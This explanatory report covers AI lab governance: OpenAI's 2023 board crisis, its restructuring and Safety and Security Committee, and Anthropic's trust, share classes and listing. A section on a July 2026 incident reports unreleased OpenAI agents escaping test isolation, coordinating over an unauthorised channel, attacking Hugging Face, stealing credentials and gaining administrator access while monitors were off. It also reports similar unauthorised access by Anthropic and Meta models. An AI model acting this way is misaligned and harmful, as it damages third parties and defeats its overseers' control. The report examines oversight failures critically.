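Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return, but acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Altman took part in the same discussions. GeekWire reports that in one group text, Microsoft's technology chief gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. That is legally correct, but Microsoft and Altman had helped select the candidates the directors chose from.

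### Bad judgment or weak power

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without telling important partners in advance, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

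WilmerHale's account and Sutskever's testimony both support the view that the directors used their power badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His memo suggested that the directors talk to several people, but he could not remember discussing that suggestion with them, and he did not check Murati's accounts with the people involved. Nadella, whose company had $13 billion at stake, said he could not get a clear answer about what Altman had done. Employees did not get one either, so they had little reason to side with directors many of them hardly knew.

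A better-prepared board would probably have lost less badly. It could have investigated for longer, found a committed successor and shown the staff its evidence. Some employees might then have supported it, and a split workforce would have been less of a threat. But an open investigation would have warned Altman, who had the loyalty of much of the staff and controlled much of what the directors knew. The board acted in secret partly because its position was weak, and the secrecy made the dismissal look arbitrary.

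Preparation would not have stopped Microsoft from offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Toner said the offer changed the directors' calculation. According to Luciano-Adams, she also said it made the staff's threat to resign much more credible. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under the Charter, which puts humanity's interests above the company's survival. But destroying OpenAI would not have made anyone safer if its staff had moved to Microsoft together and continued the same work without a nonprofit board.

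Musk had therefore been largely right in 2017 about the power to leave, at least when nearly all the staff use it together. Unlike Google in its talks with DeepMind, OpenAI's directors had no second lab to fall back on. Microsoft, which supplied their computers, was also offering to hire their staff.

OpenAI's new directors were less likely than their predecessors to try to dismiss Altman. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders for the board because he did not think the challenge was safety. The Mendocino Voice reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team.

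### What the employees' shares did

The directors were supposed to restrain the company, but the 2019 partnership had given its employees a financial interest in it. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. An employee who owned 0.01% of the company could have expected to sell that stake for up to $8.6 million. If the dismissal had ruined OpenAI, those shares might have been worth nothing. Bringing Altman back was the most obvious way to save the sale.

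With Microsoft's offer, employees would have lost less money by carrying out their threat to leave. Divided evenly among 770 people, $29 billion would have come to about $38 million each. The amounts would presumably have varied, but the size of the offer suggests that Nadella expected to compensate employees for the shares they would give up.

Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares and still voted to dismiss Altman. He said in his deposition that he was not worried about losing them, and said he changed his mind because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. Other employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, anger at an unexplained decision or pressure from colleagues. Nobody can separate these motives with much confidence, since employees who trusted Altman and those who wanted to sell their shares both had reason to sign.

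The shares still gave staff a financial interest in one side of the dispute. OpenAI's rules barred directors with a stake from voting on conflicts between profit and the mission, but employees with a stake could still resign together. Altman's 2015 plan to pay researchers with a share of Y Combinator's start-ups would have reduced this problem, because the value of that share would not have depended on who ran OpenAI. But it would have made recruiting harder once competitors were offering stakes in their own companies.

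## OpenAI's restructuring and the test of its safety committee

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board still legally controlled a company whose investors wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have suited those investors. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran itself, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for health care, education and science. Under that plan the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change.

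The attorneys general of California and Delaware would not accept this. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and both officials have a duty to protect charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Unlike the directors who had dismissed Altman, the attorneys general did not need the support of OpenAI's staff or Microsoft. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October, after making 20 commitments to the two states.

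### The Foundation's powers

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. When the deal closed, the Foundation had a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls the company through separate governance shares, called Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what these shares allow the Foundation to do. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

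| Decision | Who makes it | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | No special notice |
| Remove a director | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the stockholder vote | No special notice |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
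| Change the company's mission, or sell control of it | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice |
| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Probably 21 days' notice, as a change of control |

Stockholders could try to remove directors they think are too cautious, but it would be difficult. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If each share carries one vote, outvoting the Foundation would require Microsoft and about 84% of the remaining investors and employees, based on October 2025 holdings.

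On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter lets directors consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not balance it against other interests, as public benefit corporation law normally requires. If delaying a model by three months would cost stockholders $1 billion, the directors must ignore that loss. However, a director who wants to release the model can still argue that the money would pay for research that serves the mission, or that a less careful competitor would get ahead. OpenAI makes this argument easier by describing its structure as one in which the mission and commercial success "advance together".

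The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. The rule certainly covers decisions by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but Not For Private Gain regrets that it does not explicitly extend to other areas where profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Altman as one of its first four members and the power only to make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). The board gave it more authority that September, in a document that OpenAI has not published. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend the company's board meetings and see the board's papers. The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs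 the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to OpenAI, works mainly on AI safety and robustness.

The attorneys general cannot veto changes to this structure, but they get time to go to court, and the 21 days do not start until California has received all the material facts. The Foundation must also pay for outside experts if California wants help reviewing a deal. This is a stronger outside check than PBC law alone, which lets only large stockholders sue over how a board balances competing interests. But California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The first commitment in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state, and if the attorney general pressed too hard, California could lose jobs and tax revenue.

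### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business as general partner, and the mission took priority in every decision. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead appoints the directors who manage the business, and the mission has absolute priority only on safety and security. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. That promise no longer applies, and the Foundation has no special rights over AGI beyond its power over directors and safety.

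The restructuring also abolished the profit cap on investors' returns. In exchange the Foundation received a much larger ordinary stake, and whether that was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit was due $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion and everything after that. Suppose OpenAI had paid out the first $275 billion in proportion to each owner's target. If T is the total payout in billions of dollars, the old and new arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit when

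6.08 + (T − 275) = 0.26 × T, which gives T ≈ 363.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The actual crossover would have been higher, because Microsoft's cap was due to rise every year and later investors also had caps. After four of those increases, the old terms would have overtaken the new ones only at nearly $500 billion. The new stake is therefore safer for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but worth much less if AGI makes the company's owners extremely rich, which is the case the cap was designed for.

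The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the lost upside the warrant restores. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations monitoring OpenAI, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed the price was fair. Delaware did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement did not include the firm's valuation.

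Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the SSC. That risk seems small, because the warrant's value depends on the share price in 2040 rather than next quarter's. The Foundation's 26% stake is more likely to bias the SSC. If the SSC had halted a release in October 2025 and OpenAI Group had lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would have lost $13 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

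### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use what they were given for a public purpose. He wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to charity.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether such a trust had existed or been breached. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge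 thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

The attorneys general are now the most likely people to raise that question again. The California Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had supplied accurate and complete information, and reserved all other rights. If OpenAI withheld something important, the state could argue that its agreement no longer applies.

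### A board that mostly supervises itself

The trial also produced the best public evidence of how the SSC works. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information before final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's compliance with its commitments.

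The old board formally had more power than the SSC, but lost it within days of trying to dismiss Altman. The SSC has used its power several times and still has it, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

The committee's parent board is not very independent of the company. For most of the first year, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. Altman sits on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. If the Foundation's board thinks the company's directors have neglected the mission, it has to dismiss its own members. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Directors unfamiliar with the business would also have had trouble following it, as the board did in 2023, when it depended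 on Altman for information. The California Attorney General required annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

Training can do little about some of their outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written for the first anniversary of the restructuring, lists several. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

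California and Delaware had given the OpenAI Foundation a year to appoint a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) until 2021, and then founded a nonprofit alignment research centre. His appointment meant that two of the 11 directors did not serve on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, which is true of the number of directors but gives too little credit to the choice of Christiano.

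In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

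A public report would help them do so. OpenAI promised the two states one at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. The coalition wanted the report to include the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, the dates of the SSC's interventions and its budget.

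### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked another company, at a stage when the SSC had no release to halt. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in what it believed were isolated environments, but AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, got out. Not For Private Gain, drawing on later reports by OpenAI and outside investigators, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

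OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A team noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and restarted the tests three days later. The company's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

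Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it had any part in the decision to restart the tests. Not For Private Gain therefore rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions.

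That rule may have had little to do with what went wrong. No public evidence shows that a director chose profit over safety. Technical staff made the known decisions and underestimated the danger, and a duty that binds directors cannot help if a problem never reaches them. The failure also lay partly in the whole industry's testing methods. Anthropic and Meta discovered that their models, too, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

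The episode still exposes a gap in the SSC's oversight. The memorandum lets it oversee both the development and release of models, but its clearest power applies just before a release, and unreleased models can now do serious damage. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Unless the committee has its own people inside the company, it depends on the staff it supervises to recognise a warning and pass it on.

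Outside scrutiny increased after the attack. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In November OpenAI let four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on publication, disputes and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods could help with Suleyman's worry that people who audit a lab may soon work for a rival. However, OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, and DeepMind's health reviewers lost their role when Google moved the work they were reviewing.

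### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two documents on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is its own plan for deciding when a model is safe. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and the European Union's code of practice. It can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the newer framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that several promises appear only in the older one.

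| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI stop developing a model that reaches "critical" capability? | Yes | No such commitment |
| Will outsiders test models and safeguards? | OpenAI commits to working with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Does an internal safety group judge the risks and safeguards? | Yes, the Safety Advisory Group | The group has no such assigned role |
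| Does it cover models used only inside OpenAI? | Yes | Mostly covers models released outside |

The coalition calls the newer framework watered down. A company's lawyers have reason to keep a legally enforceable document short, and OpenAI did not withdraw the older, stricter one. But laws that punish companies for breaking their own safety policies have a weakness, since a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. The newer framework also mostly excludes models that OpenAI uses internally, such as those involved in the Hugging Face attack.

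The older framework still influences decisions. When Astra, then unreleased, approached critical capability in hacking, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. But the framework did not specify what safeguards a critical model would need. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but designated Astra as critical without having done so. On 18 August, it announced new safeguards, a slower pace of training and a revision of the framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, and by early September it had still not published the revision.

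The SSC could matter a great deal here because it can demand safeguards that aren't in any framework. The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover this power because OpenAI last updated it six months before the restructuring.

### Principles on spreading power

In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them more political than the 2018 Charter and less concerned with a future AGI. OpenAI (2026) repeated them in its policy agenda that June. The first principle, "democratization", is a promise to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" as one way to spread the benefits.

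A personal AGI could make many people richer and better informed, and widespread access would make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself. OpenAI and its directors would still decide how to train the system, when to change it and who may use a stronger version, and users would have no vote. The Foundation has no shareholders, so nobody outside its board elects those directors.

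Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured. The change probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and adds explicit safety duties. The Delaware Department of Justice still says the mission includes the safe development of AGI.

### Selling shares to the public

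OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing. The listing could come in 2027 or sooner and value the company at up to $1 trillion. Aguilar and Bracy write that the OpenAI Foundation would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI explain the risks to investors, including the risk that the Foundation puts its mission ahead of the share price.

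Their warning assumes that the Foundation might do that. Lévesque (2026) doubts it in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest because AI requires so much capital. Kolter's two delays suggest there are exceptions, but no public record shows the SSC winning an argument that cost OpenAI a lot of money. OpenAI takes the opposite view in *Built to benefit everyone*, calling its structure the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". Even Not For Private Gain considered the final deal a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

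A listing would make the cost of caution more visible, because investors and employees with stock would see the share price fall on the day the SSC delayed an important model. It would also be easier to sue the board for neglecting the public benefit, because a stockholder would need only $2 million of shares instead of 2% of the company. Some of the stockholders who could then sue might want a more careful company, but most people buy shares to make money.

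The Class N stock would protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors after a listing, as long as the Foundation keeps it. The SSC's approval right is in a contract between the Foundation and the company, which they can amend if they tell the attorney general. All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the approval right would survive a listing.

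## Anthropic's trust, its founders' share and its stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing its own listing. The buyers got a claim on future profits but almost no control over the company. A trust whose members own no Anthropic stock elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth. Seven of the company's founders control the shareholder vote on nearly everything else.

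### What the trust is for

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC). They did not think PBC status was enough. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, the law does not make a PBC's directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to act in the public's interest.

Anthropic's remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who elect some of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't profit from a fast release. Anthropic phased in their power until they had the right to choose a majority of the board. The last step came in November 2024, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its facts.

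For more than four months in 2026, the trustees left one of their four board seats empty, giving up their majority in any dispute between the directors they had chosen and those the shareholders had chosen. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director as of early October. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Shareholders had chosen the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three to three, Dario Amodei could break the tie as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest.

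### The trustees

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. One seat is vacant.

Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on it. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". This matters less if the trustees only have to recognise dishonest or reckless management than if they have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. For that judgement, they would depend on the company's own researchers, as OpenAI's safety committee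 does.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit board also chooses its own members, but two attorneys general supervise it as a charity. Anthropic's trust, according to loops, does not have to make any public filings.

The vacancy arose in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But the ban on owning stock is meant to stop trustees from profiting by pleasing management, and a senior job at the company can come with a great deal of stock. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would close that gap.

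Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further, saying the trust can block important decisions. It may be able to block them if its directors have a majority and vote together. But the trust's share carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, so the trustees can't veto a merger simply by voting against it.

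### Five classes of stock

The founders' extra votes are much newer than the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described them in 2026 as the first such votes for Anthropic's leaders, meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October set out the result.

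| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
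| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors assigned to the trust | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors who do not belong to the trust. Management and the board decide on model releases, so Classes F and T matter mainly because they determine who sits on the board.

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 1.7 billion shares, roughly 9% of the company at its listing valuation. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with a little under 2% of the company, about the same stake as Larkfield's founder. Unlike her, they could sell or donate nearly all their ordinary shares and keep the same power, because the votes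 belong to the Class F share, which new stock cannot dilute.

The prospectus describes the founders' giving pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. A charity that receives stock does not always control the votes attached to it. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charitable shareholders, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

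Ben Mann is the only Anthropic founder with no part in the company that holds the Class F share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". The seven founders in the group cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if everyone votes, whereas eight could.

### How three votes would turn out

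Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish all its safety tests a month before each release. If the founders vote against the proposal, it fails by at least 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every public shareholder votes in favour. The founders could also block a proposal for faster releases that every public shareholder supported. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

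The public can win a vote if the founders cannot agree. Suppose each founder has one vote, and three support the pension fund's proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. The Class F share must then be voted in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes support the proposal, they contribute 29.9 percentage points and the Class F share adds 30.1, so the proposal passes with 60%. In effect, the public decides the question as if Class F did not exist. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

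In a dispute over the board, the trustees have more power than public shareholders but still may not win. If they concluded that the directors were ignoring a dangerous flaw, they could dismiss and replace any of the three directors they elect directly. They could not remove the shareholders' three directors, because the founders' votes decide who holds those seats. The seventh director could break a tie. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust nominates this director but can appoint or remove one only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

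The trust can therefore replace three of the seven directors against the founders' wishes. Dismissing the chief executive takes four votes, so the trustees would also need to persuade either the seventh director, whom the founders' committee had accepted, or one of the shareholders' directors. Before the listing, the company's charter let the trust elect four directors, and loops found no provision in it for shareholders to overrule the trust. The trust's position looks weaker under the new arrangement, though an unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trustees' choice of directors.

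Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic, normally requires an independent nominating committee. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on a committee that can frustrate the trust.

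Employees may decide some of these disputes, since Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The nominating committee would probably refer a contested decision to the holders of Class E stock, who otherwise vote on very little. That vote would give Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in November 2023 by threatening to resign.

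Staff know more about the company than public shareholders do, and some of them would recognise a real safety problem. But many own ordinary stock that could fall if the trustees won, giving them the same conflict of interest that OpenAI's employees faced. According to Rijo, Class E stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' employees from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but researchers who leave in protest and join another lab also lose their vote.

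### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Four founders could leave without triggering this, but a fifth departure would start the 90-day period. If the remaining members still decided by majority, two of the last three could cast 50.1% of the vote shortly before the share lapsed.

After that, Class A holders would decide the general vote. They still could not take over quickly, because directors would serve staggered three-year terms, and a hostile buyer could contest only about a third of the seats each year. Most large American companies have moved away from staggered boards because investors dislike them, but Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into authoritarian hands.

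Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, since the Class T share has no expiry date. The prospectus also addresses the possibility that the Class T share ends up with somebody who does not support the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This offers some protection, but the legal test is lenient enough that a determined new holder could do a lot of damage.

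### Who can change or abolish the trust

Critics have questioned the trust's independence almost since it began. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. The article added that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic did reserve that power to stockholders, as a failsafe against trustees who misused theirs. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement:

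- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

The required majority was to rise over time, on the theory that the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. According to Longterm Wiki, the majority had reached 85% of the voting power for at least one kind of amendment by November 2025.

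That figure predates the listing, and Anthropic has since rewritten its charter, so the threshold may have changed. If it still applies and the Class F share counts towards it, the public could not abolish the trust over the founders' objections, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. To abolish it themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Amazon and Google could not use their Class N stock to help them.

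An 85% rule would protect the trust well against impatient investors and fairly well against the founders. It would offer little protection if both wanted the same thing, for instance after a cautious decision had halved the share price. The founders also don't need to abolish the trust, because its majority depends on a director their own committee can reject.

For the trust's first three years, the public argued about it without seeing its terms. In early October 2026 loops was still calling for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Later that month the company filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus, Rijo reports. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that a listed company's incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as Anthropic's special governance mechanisms. The filing of those agreements is good evidence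 for his view, since three years of criticism from people worried about AI safety had not led Anthropic to publish them.

### The listing in November 2026

Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November. Faisal reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from the offering and a simultaneous private sale of stock.

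Mowshowitz estimates that the company already had $131 billion on hand. The two sums total about $248 billion, a little over a quarter of the more than $895 billion it expects to spend in the coming years. Customers will have to pay for much of the rest, but Anthropic may also need to borrow or sell more stock.

Anthropic's need to raise money limits how far special shares can protect the founders from investors, because investors who can't outvote the founders can still decline to buy new shares. Suppose Anthropic cancels an important model and its share price falls from $83 to $60. The founders would keep their jobs, but Anthropic would have to sell 833 million new shares to raise another $50 billion, instead of 602 million.

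The listing also made it easier to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. When Anthropic was private and worth $965 billion in May 2026, the 2% stake needed to sue would have cost more than $19 billion. Now $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, is enough. A charity or a group of worried citizens could raise that much, but winning would still be difficult.

### Amazon and Google as investors

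Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and own part of the company. Their Class N stock has the same claim on profits as Class A stock but no votes. It converts to Class A stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale would therefore add voters to the public's 49.9% without affecting the founders' 50.1%. Amazon has accepted a 12% limit on its stake, Rijo reports.

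Without this arrangement, two of Anthropic's competitors could have voted on its directors. But investors can also exert influence through the terms of their funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's depends on computing capacity. Anthropic has blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a major model by three months would cause it to miss a target. If it would, Google could influence Anthropic's decision on a delay without any voting rights.

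Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock at the listing reduced this leverage. The purchase gave Anthropic cash immediately, and in return the amount still available under Google's conditional financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner. Half of the $20 billion therefore no longer depends on Anthropic meeting conditions.

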